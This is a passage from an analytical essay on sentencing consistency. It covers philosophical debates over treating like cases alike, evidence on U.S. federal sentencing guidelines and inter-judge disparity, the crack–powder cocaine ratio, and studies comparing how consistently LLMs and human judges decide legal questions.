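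He also saw that the standard comes from different places. A judge applying a law can take it from that law. If a statute orders a lower sentence for robbers under 21, Judge B has to give one, and refusing is an error whether or not B thinks youth should matter. But people asking whether the statute is just can't find the answer in the statute, and they may never agree because their moral outlooks differ. This partly answers the question of which variation is unwanted. Judges who treat a fact differently are producing noise if the law has settled whether that fact counts, but if it hasn't, A and B may both be applying the law correctly.

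Peter Westen went further in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). He argued that the principle adds nothing once we have the outside values we need to decide who is alike and how to treat them. If 19-year-old robbers deserve 4 years, each should get 4 years because he deserves it, and we don't need to compare him with anyone. Westen also thought talk of equality causes confusion. Burton's *Comment On "Empty Ideas"* quotes Westen's proposal to banish equality "from moral and legal discourse as an explanatory norm."

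The argument works when there is exactly one right sentence, but it has trouble when the law permits several. Suppose the law allows anything from 4 to 6 years and gives nobody a right to the minimum. One robber gets 4 years, and another whose case is the same in every relevant way gets 6. The second robber can't say that 6 years is more than he deserves, but he can complain that he was treated worse than someone just like him and that nobody can give him a reason. Westen could reply that the robber also has a right not to suffer unexplained differences in treatment. But that right depends on a comparison with another person, which is what Westen said we could do without. Waldron makes the related point that treating like cases alike may matter in itself in a community whose members disagree about justice.

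### Individual treatment

Many judges think consistency can be unfair because it ignores the person in front of them. Kate Stith, a law professor, and José Cabranes, a federal judge, wrote that sentencing needs "insight" and "equity" and has to take account of the complexities of the individual case. Heller's *Impersonal Rules vs Discretion and Kadi Justice* reproduces a passage of *Noise* that quotes them. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein discuss this kind of objection under the heading of dignity. They still favor reducing noise, though according to SuperSummary's study guide they accept that people don't want to feel like "cogs" in a machine and that a noisy process can let people feel heard.

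Kahneman gave a more specific answer in *Try to design an approach to making a judgment*, an interview with Sara Frueh (2022). He said a system should make room for "deal-breakers", facts so important that they clearly change the decision. He distrusts other details because people weigh them wrongly and often decide worse as they learn more. This argument is strong for predictions, where we can check whether the extra details helped, but weaker for sentencing. To say that a judge gives too much weight to a defendant's sick child, we need to know the proper weight, and that may be what judges disagree about.

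People who demand individual treatment partly want the court to consider everything relevant about them, which is compatible with consistency. If having a sick child counts for one defendant, it should count equally for the next. A tool that ignores the child treats unlike cases alike, much as a system trained on the Houston bail database would miss how badly a victim was hurt. Including more facts would fix this without requiring judges to disagree about them.

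People also want someone to listen and answer, and a perfectly accurate prison sentence from a computer might not satisfy that. Kay quotes the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, who thought tolerating a system that convicts one innocent person in a hundred despite every jury's best efforts was very different from telling juries to aim for that rate. A court that knowingly used a machine whose sentences were all a year too long would be closer to setting such a target. But a court that assigns defendants to judges whose sentences it knows differ by years can't claim to be surprised by the resulting harm.

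### The lottery

The main difficulty in defending the disagreement between Judges A and B is that a 19-year-old who appears before B serves two more years than one who appears before A, only because the court assigned them to different judges. This is true even if both judges have thought carefully about youth and have good arguments.

Waldron shows that careful reasoning by each judge doesn't solve this. In his example, one judge gives a forger 15 years and would have given an armed robber 30. A second judge gives an armed robber 10 years and would have given a forger 5. Both think robbery is the more serious crime and try to keep their sentences in proportion, yet the forger serves five years longer than the robber. Neither judge was careless or moody, and the second set her scale lower to leave room above robbery for rape and murder.

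Waldron accepts that experienced lawyers can often predict what each judge will do, but this doesn't help much, because two defendants whose lawyers both know the odds may still get different sentences for the same crime. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin offered a different defense. He thought citizens can demand that every judge honestly look for the most principled reading of the law as a whole, but not that all judges reach the same conclusion. Waldron replies that this does little for the person who gets the worse result.

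He thinks the lottery can end only if a single judge or panel passes every sentence, or if all judges are bound by one set of guidelines. Having one human judge or panel pass every sentence is impractical in a large country. A computer program could do it, which is much of the appeal of AI here, but someone would still have to choose between the scale that gives a robber 30 years and the one that gives him 10.

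That choice should be made publicly. Judge B's policy on youth may never appear in writing, so nobody can contest it, and it binds only the defendants who happen to draw B. A legislature or commission can hear both sides, publish a rule with reasons and change it later. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Youthful Individuals* (2024) summarizes one such decision, an amendment to the federal guidelines under which a defendant's youth at the time of the crime may justify a sentence below the recommended range. The Commission cited evidence that changes in thinking continue into the mid-20s and affect how far people are to blame. The amendment strengthened A's position, but the word "may" leaves B free to give no reduction, so a young defendant's sentence can still depend on which judge hears the case.

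Many disputes haven't even got that far. Legislators may be deadlocked, or no higher court may have heard the right case, and judges still have to sentence people in the meantime. If a court administrator or a software company imposed a one-year reduction for youth, halfway between A and B, defendants would get equal treatment under a policy that neither judge had defended and no legislature had approved. Kay also argues that judges need room to adapt past practice to changing norms. Waldron doubts that law can eliminate the lottery. A simple rule, such as a cap on punitive damages at ten times the actual loss, may be too crude, and a subtler one needs interpretation, so judges would differ again.

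I find the lottery objection strongest where a body with authority could decide but hasn't bothered to, and weaker where it has tried and found no agreement to build on. Stephen Breyer, who helped write the first federal sentencing guidelines before he joined the Supreme Court, described the second situation in a remark that Kay quotes. Asked why the commission had relied on past sentences instead of working out a rational system, he said it couldn't do otherwise because there were "such good arguments all over the place pointing in opposite directions."

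## What did sentencing guidelines do to disparity and to legal change?

Stephen Breyer and his fellow members of the U.S. Sentencing Commission wrote common guidelines for decisions that federal judges had previously made individually. The guidelines took effect in November 1987, bound judges until 2005 and have been advisory since. They are the longest trial so far of enforced consistency among experts. In the early years, judges' sentences became more similar, while the 100-to-1 sentencing ratio between crack and powder cocaine did not change.

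### From Frankel's complaint to the Sentencing Reform Act

In *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* (1973), Frankel called judges' almost unchecked power over sentences "terrifying and intolerable." Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, recall his example that some judges gave draft evaders the maximum sentence, while others gave almost no prison time to people who had broken the law on principle. Frankel didn't say which judges were right. He wanted a commission to write rules for all of them, and suggested that computers might help judges think in a more orderly way.

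The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 drew support from liberals who disliked unequal treatment and conservatives who disliked lenient judges, and its main sponsors were Edward Kennedy and Strom Thurmond. The Act created the US Sentencing Commission to write guidelines, replaced open-ended sentences with fixed ones, allowed appeals against sentences and dropped rehabilitation as a goal of punishment (Congressional Research Service, 2009). By dropping rehabilitation, Congress also settled a contested question about the purpose of punishment. Consistency didn't require this, since judges could all have followed a rule that gave rehabilitation weight.

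Many judges resisted. *Reviewing the Sentencing Guidelines* (Schanzenbach and Tiller, 2008) reports that more than a hundred trial courts struck the Act down before the Supreme Court upheld it in 1989.

### One box out of 258

The guidelines convert a crime and a criminal record into a range of months in prison. Their central table has 43 rows for the seriousness of the offense and six columns for the offender's record. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Rita v. United States* (2007) shows how a court finds the right range.

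A jury convicted Victor Rita of lying to a grand jury that was investigating a company's machine-gun kits. For this kind of perjury, the calculation starts from the level of the crime under investigation, which was 26, and subtracts 6, so Rita was in row 20. His five counts all came from one incident, so the guidelines treated them as one. His 1986 conviction was too old to count, which put him in column I, the lowest. Row 20 and column I meet at 33 to 41 months. The range is narrow because the Act generally limits the top to 25 percent above the bottom, and 33 months plus 25 percent is just over 41.

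Rita asked for less than 33 months because he was in poor health, feared revenge in prison for his past work in law enforcement, and had served in the armed forces for over 25 years. None of this had affected his row or column in the sentencing table. The judge heard these arguments and sentenced him to 33 months.

The commissioners based most of the numbers in the sentencing table on judges' past sentences. They examined 10,000 presentence reports, then adjusted past practice where they thought it irrational or where Congress had told them to. Apart from those adjustments, the guidelines are close to the machine that gave every defendant the panel's average sentence.

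For drugs, the commissioners based the sentencing table on the minimum sentences Congress had passed in 1986 rather than on past practice. They assigned level 26 to the amount of crack or powder cocaine that brought a five-year minimum. For a first offender, that level meant 63 to 78 months, just above the minimum. They then applied the 100-to-1 ratio of powder to crack to quantities the statute didn't mention.

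### Did judges come closer together?

Anderson and colleagues compared judges who worked in the same courthouse, before and after the guidelines. They kept 26 offices where each judge's mix of drug, violent, fraud and other cases was consistent with random assignment. This left 77,201 cases from July 1981 to December 1993. Even equally severe judges will have slightly different average sentences by chance, so the researchers used a model that estimates and removes the spread due to chance.

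In 1986–87, the average sentences of two typical judges in the same office differed by about 17 percent, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93, the difference was about 11 percent, or 3.9 months. The fall is proportionally smaller in months because the mean sentence rose from 29 months to 35. In a separate study, Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback found that the identity of the judge explained 2.32 percent of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and about half as much ten years later.

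The guidelines may not have caused the whole decline. About half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 were still outside them, and the mandatory minimums of 1986 were coming into use in the same years. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the minimums contributed substantially. In their most cautious comparison, which followed the same judges from 1986–87 to 1989–90, the difference fell only from about 17 to 13 percent, and chance could explain that. Before 1987, parole boards also had their own grid, which may have evened out the time prisoners actually served.

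Like other comparisons of averages, these studies miss pattern noise, though the narrow ranges probably reduced that too.

The guidelines stopped being mandatory in January 2005, for a reason unrelated to noise. In *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court held that they violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were raising sentences based on facts that no jury had found. According to the Justice Department's brief in *Claiborne v. United States*, the Court removed the provision that required a guideline sentence but still required courts to consider the range. In December 2007, the Court gave judges more freedom. In *Gall*, it barred appeals courts from presuming that a sentence outside the range is unreasonable, and in *Kimbrough*, it allowed judges to reject a guideline because they disagree with its policy.

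To see what this did, Yang matched the Commission's records, which omit judges' names, to other data that include them (*Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, 2013). She kept 163 courthouses where defendants' age, sex, race, schooling and number of dependents did not depend on the judge, which left 270,334 cases. The table gives the effect of being assigned a judge one standard deviation from the courthouse average, meaning one harsher, or more lenient, than about five in six colleagues.

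| Period | Extra months from a harsher judge | The same, without mandatory-minimum charges | Extra chance of a sentence below the range from a more lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2000 to April 2003 (binding) | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 points |
| May 2003 to January 2005 (binding, stricter appeals) | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 points |
| January 2005 to November 2007 (advisory) | 4.7 | 2.4 | 5.9 points |
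| December 2007 to September 2009 (advisory, after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*) | 5.3 | 3.3 | 7.4 points |

The last column leaves out reductions that prosecutors requested for defendants who had helped them.

Yang concludes that differences between judges doubled after the guidelines became advisory. The figures in the first column do double, but half of the increase came before *Booker*, while the guidelines were still binding. Among cases without a mandatory-minimum charge, nearly all of the increase came before *Booker*. The last column is better evidence that judges used their new freedom, because differences in how often they sentenced below the guideline range were smallest just before *Booker* and more than twice as large by the end.

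If judges' severity follows a bell curve, a standard deviation of 5.3 months means two randomly chosen judges differ by about 6 months on average, compared with 4.9 months before the guidelines. This doesn't prove that judges are now further apart than in 1986, because Yang counted only people who went to prison, whereas Anderson and colleagues included acquittals and dismissals as zeros.

Habits formed under the mandatory guidelines seem to have slowed the growth of differences between judges. In the published version of the study, Yang (2014) reports that judges appointed after *Booker* were less anchored to the guidelines than those who had worked under the mandatory system. If so, differences might keep growing as the earlier appointees retire. The differences also vary by courthouse. Using sentences from 2016 to 2020, TRAC found that judges' median sentences were identical in seven of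 159 courthouses and differed by more than 60 months in five.

### What Stith and Cabranes objected to

Kate Stith, who co-wrote the 1999 study, was also a leading critic of the guidelines. In *Fear of Judging* (1998), she and José Cabranes argued that the guidelines had replaced a judge's moral judgment with arithmetic. The weight of the drugs or the amount of money stolen moved a defendant up the sentencing table in precise steps, while the defendant's character and family usually counted for little. They also complained that the Commission seldom explained its rules. When judges know the reason for a rule, they can argue that it doesn't apply to an unusual case, as they do when they distinguish precedents. That is hard to do with an unexplained number.

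Some early supporters of the guidelines changed their minds. In 1987, Stephen Trott urged the Commission on behalf of the Justice Department to leave judges little discretion. After becoming a judge, he wrote in 1994 that "the cure is worse than the disease," in a letter that Anderson and colleagues quote.

Stith and Cabranes also objected that the guidelines moved power from judges to prosecutors. Prosecutors chose the charge, and a charge's mandatory minimum overrides the range in the table. One prosecutor might bring a charge with a ten-year minimum where another would accept five years for the same conduct. A defendant who helps to convict others can get a sentence below the minimum, but only if the prosecutor asks for it. The share of cases with sentences reduced for such help rose from under 5 percent in 1989 to nearly 20 percent in the mid-1990s. Prosecutors and defense lawyers could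 also agree on the facts that determined the defendant's row in the table. In a 1996 survey, chief probation officers in two-thirds of the districts that responded said guilty pleas often came with such an agreement.

The measured fall in disparity therefore leaves out part of the noise. Anderson and colleagues compared only judges, so their results would not show differences between prosecutors. Judges will look perfectly consistent in a court where the prosecutor's charge fixes the sentence.

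Prosecutors seem to have responded when judges regained discretion. Yang found signs that they chose whether to bring mandatory-minimum charges partly according to which judge had the case. In *Free at Last?*, Yang reports that after *Booker* prosecutors responded to judges' greater discretion by charging Black defendants with offenses that carried binding minimum sentences, and that racial disparities were greater among judges appointed after the ruling. But Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi followed cases from arrest to sentence and found no evidence that *Booker* had increased racial disparity, according to a summary in the American Judges Association's *The Effects of United States v. Booker* (2013). All three researchers agree that decisions made before sentencing have a large effect on the result. Studies of the sentencing stage alone miss that effect.

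### Crack and powder cocaine

In 1995, the Commission voted 4 to 3 to treat crack and powder cocaine alike. Amendments to the guidelines take effect automatically unless Congress acts, but Congress passed a bill rejecting this one, and President Clinton signed it on October 30. Sidhu and Wilhelm (2025), in *Amending the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines*, count more than 800 amendments that the Commission proposed between 1987 and 2024. Congress rejected only two of them, the cocaine amendment and one on money laundering from the same year.

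For the next ten years, a judge who thought the ratio was wrong could do little about it. The rules allowed a departure if the case was atypical in a way the Commission had not adequately considered, or if the prosecutor asked for one because the defendant had cooperated, but an ordinary crack case met neither condition.

*Kimbrough* removed that obstacle in 2007. Derrick Kimbrough had pleaded guilty in Virginia to dealing crack and powder cocaine and to having a gun. His guideline range was 228 to 270 months, but it would have been 97 to 106 months if all of his cocaine had been powder. The trial judge thought the range was far too high and gave him 180 months. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that the Commission had taken the crack ratio from the 1986 statute without using its own evidence about past sentences, so the judge was entitled to disagree with the ratio. But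 180 months was also the mandatory minimum for his crimes taken together, so the judge could go no lower, and Kimbrough still got 83 months more than the bottom of the range for powder.

Only Congress could change the minimums. The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010, which set the 18-to-1 ratio, raised the amount of crack that triggers a five-year minimum from 5 grams to 28. The First Step Act of 2018 extended the change to people sentenced before 2010, as FAMM had urged, but not to all of them. In *Terry v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the 2018 act covers only people whose offenses had carried a mandatory minimum, according to the National Association for Public Defense's *Terry v. U.S.* This excluded some people convicted of selling very small amounts. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but wrote that "some people have been left behind," as Roll Call's *Justices split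 with Congress on interpretation of landmark drug sentencing law* (2021) reports.

A bill to end the difference, the EQUAL Act, passed the House by 361 votes to 66 in September 2021 but stalled in the Senate (Princeton SPIA, 2024). In December 2022, supporters hoped to include cocaine sentencing reform in a large spending bill. Shortly before that bill appeared, Attorney General Merrick Garland told federal prosecutors to treat crack and powder cocaine alike. Republicans who had been open to a deal reportedly backed out because of his memo, according to Townhall's *Congress Misses Another Chance to Correct Blatantly Unjust Crack Penalties* (2022). Garland's attempt to get around the law may thus have helped keep it in place, and a later attorney general can withdraw his memo. Senators reintroduced the EQUAL Act in 2023, but it died when that Congress ended in January 2025, according to BillTrack50's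 *S524* (2023). The ratio is still 18 to 1 in 2026.

Changing a sentencing law also doesn't automatically help people already in prison. A different part of the First Step Act shortened some sentences for gun crimes, but only for future cases. In May 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that prisoners can't use the gap between the sentence they received and the one they would get today as grounds for early release, despite a 2023 policy statement by the Commission (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2026). *A freed man faces life back in prison* (Whitehurst, 2026) describes Patrick Dewayne Smith, whom a judge released in 2024 after he had served 13 years for a nonviolent drug crime. He could now go back to prison for life. About a dozen people are in his position.

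In *Second Looks for Sentencing Equality*, Weiss (2026) argues for laws that let judges reduce old sentences case by case. Judges would use this power unevenly, which would add some noise, but he thinks it would reduce disparity overall because it could correct differences that prosecutors and legislatures had created.

### Departures as information

In the *Rita* opinion, Breyer described a process he hoped would "help the Guidelines constructively evolve over time." A judge who gives a sentence outside the range explains why, and an appeals court decides whether the sentence is reasonable. The Commission collects the results nationwide, can consult prosecutors, defense lawyers and criminologists, and revises the guidelines if it sees a problem. Breyer expected judges' reasons to be useful because a judge meets the defendant and knows the case better than the Commission can.

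On this view, some variance is useful. If hundreds of judges sentence below the range for the same kind of case and give the same reason, the Commission learns something it couldn't have learned if they had all complied.

The binding guidelines produced much less of this information. Judges could depart from them in unusual cases, so the Commission could learn which unusual facts it had overlooked. But a judge who thought a rule was wrong for ordinary cases had to apply it anyway, so the sentence looked the same as one from a judge who agreed with the rule. *Kimbrough* made that disagreement visible.

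*Rita* may have weakened the process a little. The Court allowed appeals courts to presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable, and it conceded that this might encourage judges to sentence within it. It also held that a judge who follows the guidelines in a typical case needn't say much. Rita's judge gave almost no explanation beyond calling 33 months "appropriate." Most of the reasons that reach the Commission will therefore come from judges who depart from the range, and the Commission can't easily tell whether judges who stay within it agree with it or merely find it convenient.

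The Commission does revise its rules. In 2010 it changed its policy so that an unusual record of military service could justify a lower sentence, an argument that had failed for Rita three years earlier. Revision can be fairly quick. According to its *Federal Register Notice* (2026), the U.S. Sentencing Commission published the first proposals for this year's amendments in December 2025, held hearings in February and March, and set November 1, 2026 as their effective date. Law360's *Why Wait?* reports that lawyers for white-collar defendants persuaded some judges to take the coming reductions into account early, which is much easier when the guidelines are only advisory.

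Judges prefer the advisory system. In a 2010 survey by the Commission, which Yang cites, 75 percent of trial judges said it best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and 3 percent chose the mandatory guidelines. The judges had a stake in the answer, since the question was partly about their own power.

### England and Wales

England and Wales have guidelines that are binding but much looser than the American ones. Under a 2009 law, courts must follow them unless that would be contrary to the interests of justice. The Sentencing Council, an independent body made up mostly of judges, writes a separate guideline for each main type of crime. Each has steps for assessing harm and blame, a starting point, and a list of facts that can raise or lower the sentence. Any sentence within the guideline's full range meets the duty to stay in range. For burglary of a home, that range runs from a community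 order to six years in custody, whereas the American range in Rita's case spanned eight months.

In March 2025, the Council published a guideline on when courts should ask for a pre-sentence report. Courts would normally need one for offenders in certain groups, including young adults, women and people from ethnic, cultural or faith minorities. The Council pointed to unexplained differences in sentencing between ethnic groups and thought better information would help. Critics said the rule would treat people differently because of their race or religion. Both sides appealed to equal treatment but disagreed about which differences between offenders a court should notice, a question Hart thought the principle leaves open.

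The Justice Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, asked the Council to change the guideline, and it refused. The Council suspended the guideline the day before it was due to take effect, when she was about to introduce a bill. By June, Parliament had passed a law that bars the Council from using offenders' personal characteristics, such as race, religion or cultural background, as a basis for its guidance on pre-sentence reports. The system was not frozen, since politicians reversed a national rule in about three months. But no court had tried the guideline by then, so nobody learned whether the extra reports would have narrowed the differences.

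### What held the ratio in place?

Consistency alone can't explain why the cocaine ratio lasted. Congress let all but two of more than 800 guideline amendments stand, many of them while the guidelines were binding and judges' sentences were relatively similar. Each amendment could change how every federal judge sentenced, starting on a single date. If Congress had let the 1-to-1 cocaine ratio stand in 1995, every federal judge would have had to apply it, probably much sooner than lawyers could have persuaded several hundred judges one at a time.

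The obstacles to amendment explain more. A guideline amendment takes effect if Congress does nothing, but changing a statute takes both houses and usually the president. The EQUAL Act won 85 percent of the votes cast in the House and still failed. Because Congress had written the ratio into a statute, the Commission could not have removed the minimum sentences even if its 1995 amendment had taken effect.

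The word "frozen" describes the ratio better after 2021 than in 1995. In 1995 Congress considered the Commission's view and rejected it, as elected politicians are entitled to do. The ratio then had strong political support, however poor the reasons for it were. In 2021 a large majority in the House voted to abolish the difference, and the Senate's rules helped to preserve it.

Whether the guidelines were binding determined what happened to defendants while the politicians argued. Under mandatory guidelines, the delay hurt all of them. After *Kimbrough*, a judge could go four years below the bottom of the range, as Kimbrough's judge did, but another judge could apply the full ratio to an identical defendant. Making the guidelines advisory let judges avoid a bad rule, but it also brought back some of the disparity between judges that Frankel had wanted to end.

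## Are AI systems more consistent than experts?

Under the federal guidelines, several hundred judges still applied the rules, each with their own habits. A court system could instead have one program apply the rules in every case. Whether that would make decisions more consistent depends on what "consistent" means, because researchers test for four different things.

| Kind of consistency | How researchers test for it |
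|---|---|
| Fidelity to the stated law | Compare the answers with what the law requires |
| Same answer on repeated runs | Ask the identical question many times |
| Same answer when irrelevant details change | Alter the defendant's sex, for example, or the order of the arguments |
| Agreement between models | Give the same question to several systems |

A system can do well on some of these and badly on others. A program that sentenced every defendant to ten years would give the same answer on every run, and irrelevant details would never change it, but its sentences would not follow the law.

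### A war crimes appeal

AI systems have done best on fidelity in experiments that researchers first ran on real judges. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges an appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In the case, a military commander had supported forces that attacked civilians. The judges had to decide whether convicting him of aiding those crimes required proof that he had specifically directed his help toward the crimes.

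Half of the judges read an earlier tribunal decision that required no such proof, which favored upholding the conviction. The other half read one that required it. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat who later worked for reconciliation or a Serb who publicly ridiculed the tribunal. His character was irrelevant to the legal question, but the judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unrepentant man. Which precedent they read had no significant effect on their decisions.

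In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same appeal, running each of the four versions 25 times. The precedent affected its decisions, but the defendant's character did not. GPT-4o differed most from the judges when the precedent favored conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. It upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while about 40 percent of the judges did. Lawyers call this formalism, which means deciding by the stated legal rule alone, without regard to sympathy or wider consequences.

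However, GPT-4o only partly followed precedent. It upheld 98 percent of convictions when the precedent favored doing so, but still upheld roughly three-quarters when the precedent favored reversal. Posner and Saran suspect that it generally tends to uphold lower courts' decisions. The precedent was also persuasive rather than binding, so a court could lawfully decline to follow it.

The researchers then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. Telling it that real judges respond to sympathy, and that it should too, did not work. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges should sometimes depart from formal law for moral or practical reasons, it still upheld the conviction but gave realist-sounding reasons. The defendant's character made a measurable difference only when they asked GPT-4o to assess the ruling as a legal scholar instead of deciding the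 case as a judge.

Some newer models did react to sympathy cues. Llama 4 Scout was more lenient toward the sympathetic defendant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher toward him at one of its two settings. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues because the case was too long for it, so they had to use summaries. But they summarized only the trial judgment and the precedent. The cues were in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

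Ninety-one law students had also taken the test, and GPT-4o's decisions resembled theirs more than the judges'. Posner and Saran take this to suggest that GPT-4o judged worse than the professionals, since few people think students would make better judges. That doesn't quite follow, because students could be better than judges at following precedent and worse at most other parts of the job.

### Kansas or Nebraska?

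Few judges hear war crimes appeals, so the second experiment used a routine problem. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that the legal scholars Klerman and Spamann had already given to 61 federal judges. A woman is badly hurt in a car her friend is driving. A court has valued her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her all of it, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

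The answer depends on where the judge sits. Wyoming has a rule that applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard that favors the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both friends lived. In every version, the accident happened in one state and the friends lived in the other, so the rule and the standard gave opposite answers. The experimenters also varied which friend seemed more sympathetic, for example by changing a paramedic into a drug dealer.

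GPT-5 decided each of eight versions of a case 25 times and gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs. The judges gave it 52 percent of the time, close to chance. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favored the sympathetic side to a statistically significant degree.

The judges were not simply guessing, though. The table shows the percentage who gave the expected answer in each version. Each percentage comes from only about eight judges.

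| | Law requires the cap | Law requires full damages |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule), sympathetic plaintiff | 33% | 100% |
| Wyoming (rule), sympathetic defendant | 100% | 75% |
| South Dakota (standard), sympathetic plaintiff | 18% | 54% |
| South Dakota (standard), sympathetic defendant | 33% | 75% |

Three of the four lowest figures are in the column where the law required the cap. Only 31 percent of the judges applied the cap, although the law called for it in 46 percent of their cases. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a disfigured woman most of her damages. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. The Kansas Supreme Court did so in 2019, after the judges had taken part.

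Posner and Saran also doubt that every unexpected answer was a mistake. Under South Dakota's standard, judges consider where the injury happened as well as where the parties live, and they can make exceptions. One judge preferred the law of the accident state because the car was rented there and the woman was treated there. A judge who reasons this way may be using discretion that the standard grants.

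That defense is much weaker under Wyoming's rule. Across the four versions, the judges gave the expected answer an average of 77 percent of the time under the rule and 45 percent under the standard. So the fairest figure to compare with GPT-5's 100 percent is probably 77 percent, not 52. The gap is still large, but the 77 percent comes from about half of a small group of judges, who had 50 minutes and no clerks.

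Even departures from a clear rule may have value. On the realist view, judges who bend the law to avoid unjust results help the law develop and keep the public's acceptance. Posner and Saran point out that if this view is right, a perfectly formalist machine would endanger the rule of law.

Other models' scores varied widely on the same problem. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92, GPT-4o 90, o4-mini 79 and Llama 4 Maverick 75. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50. GPT-4.1 was consistent even in its errors. In every run, it applied South Dakota's standard correctly and Wyoming's rule incorrectly, perhaps because it favored the law of the friends' home state regardless of the instructions.

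### Asking the same question twice

GPT-5 was also consistent across repeated runs, since all 25 runs of each version gave the same result. Answers to harder legal questions are less stable.

An LLM writes its answer one piece of text at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece and then picking one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely piece. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely piece, so in theory the same question should always get the same answer.

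*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes picked different winners when given the same legal case more than once, even at temperature zero. The test used 500 hard questions distilled from real cases, each of which gave the facts and two parties' arguments and asked who should win. According to Posner and Saran, some models were inconsistent on up to half of the questions. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) points out that picking a winner requires accounting for every issue in a case, so a narrower question about what one word means might get steadier answers.

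More recent models are more consistent, but their answers still vary. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested 20 set-ups, counting the same model with more or less reasoning as two, on 15 appeals in which the real judges had disagreed. Five appeals came from the United States, five from Ireland, and five from England and Wales. Given only the facts and the legal issue, the set-ups gave their own more common answer between 71 and 97 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent.

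Setting an LLM's temperature to zero makes its verdicts more consistent, but some still change between runs. The best measurements come from outside law, where developers use LLMs to grade the answers of other LLMs. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports earlier tests in which graders repeated their verdict more than 95 percent of the time at temperature zero and as little as 70 percent of the time at temperature one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from one to zero cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for one model, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for another. The remaining changes probably come from the computers that run the models, which round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group users' requests. These small differences can change the verdict in a close case.

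A model can also give consistent answers one day and different ones the next week, so a court that tests its system on a single day could miss the inconsistency. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports that a model at temperature zero gave the same verdicts in 9 of 10 runs, but gave the opposite answer in all three runs six days later.

Carissa Chen, a Harvard graduate, concluded that the same model may answer the same question differently a few months later, Harvard Law School reports. She sent 16 commercial models more than 800,000 queries about 100 questions of legal interpretation. Companies also withdraw their models, so Suttle and Lillis had to replace Gemini 3 Pro with a later version in their follow-up.

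It is hard to say whether people would be more consistent. Chen argues that a person asked a question such as whether a tomato is a vegetable would probably give the same answer six months later. That is plausible for the tomato question, but the pathologists who rated the same biopsies twice were much less consistent.

In a close case, an unstable model's decision is partly a coin flip, and a human judge's may be too. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said he would rather have a person flip the coin, "so we can argue about it."

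### Details that should not matter

The largest test of whether irrelevant details change a model's output used Chinese criminal cases. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) started from 1,100 court documents and changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. It excluded crimes for which the fact could matter legally. With the temperature set to zero, 15 models changed their output in more than 15 percent of the documents on average.

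This figure counts any change, so an extra month weighs as much as an extra ten years. Some sentences would also have changed if the researchers had run the same file again. And most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step before answering.

Chance can't explain all of these changes, however, because many went in a consistent direction. Fourteen of the 15 models showed statistically significant biases. Where the defendant's sex or household registration affected the sentence, women generally got less time and people registered in rural areas generally got more. Studies of real courts have found the same patterns. The models that came closest to the real sentences were also the most biased, which suggests that they had learned the courts' biases along with their sentencing habits. Larger and newer models did no better.

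No human judges took this test. Their response to the remorseful war crimes defendant suggests that they would have struggled with it as well.

Another irrelevant detail is which side's argument a judge reads first. Suttle and Lillis reversed the order and checked whether the winner changed. The table compares how often it changed with how often two runs of the same prompt would disagree anyway. For example, if a model gives one answer 92 percent of the time and the other 8 percent, two runs disagree about 15 percent of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). This is roughly an upper limit, because two runs disagree less often overall when the model is very steady on some cases and unsteady on others.

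| | More common answer | Two identical runs disagree (up to about) | Winner changes when the order is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 97% | 6% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 93% | 13% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 92% | 15% | 11% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88% | 21% | 35% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 72% | 40% | 58% |

Suttle and Lillis conclude that order matters for nearly all the models. The evidence is good for Claude, whose verdict changed three times as often as chance would explain, and for the two small models at the bottom. But ordinary variation between runs could explain Gemini's 11 percent. The comparison is rough, because the models saw no arguments in the repeated runs.

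### Persuasion

The skill of the lawyers is a harder case, because judges must be open to persuasion to give the parties a fair hearing. But if they always side with the better speaker, they aren't deciding cases on their merits.

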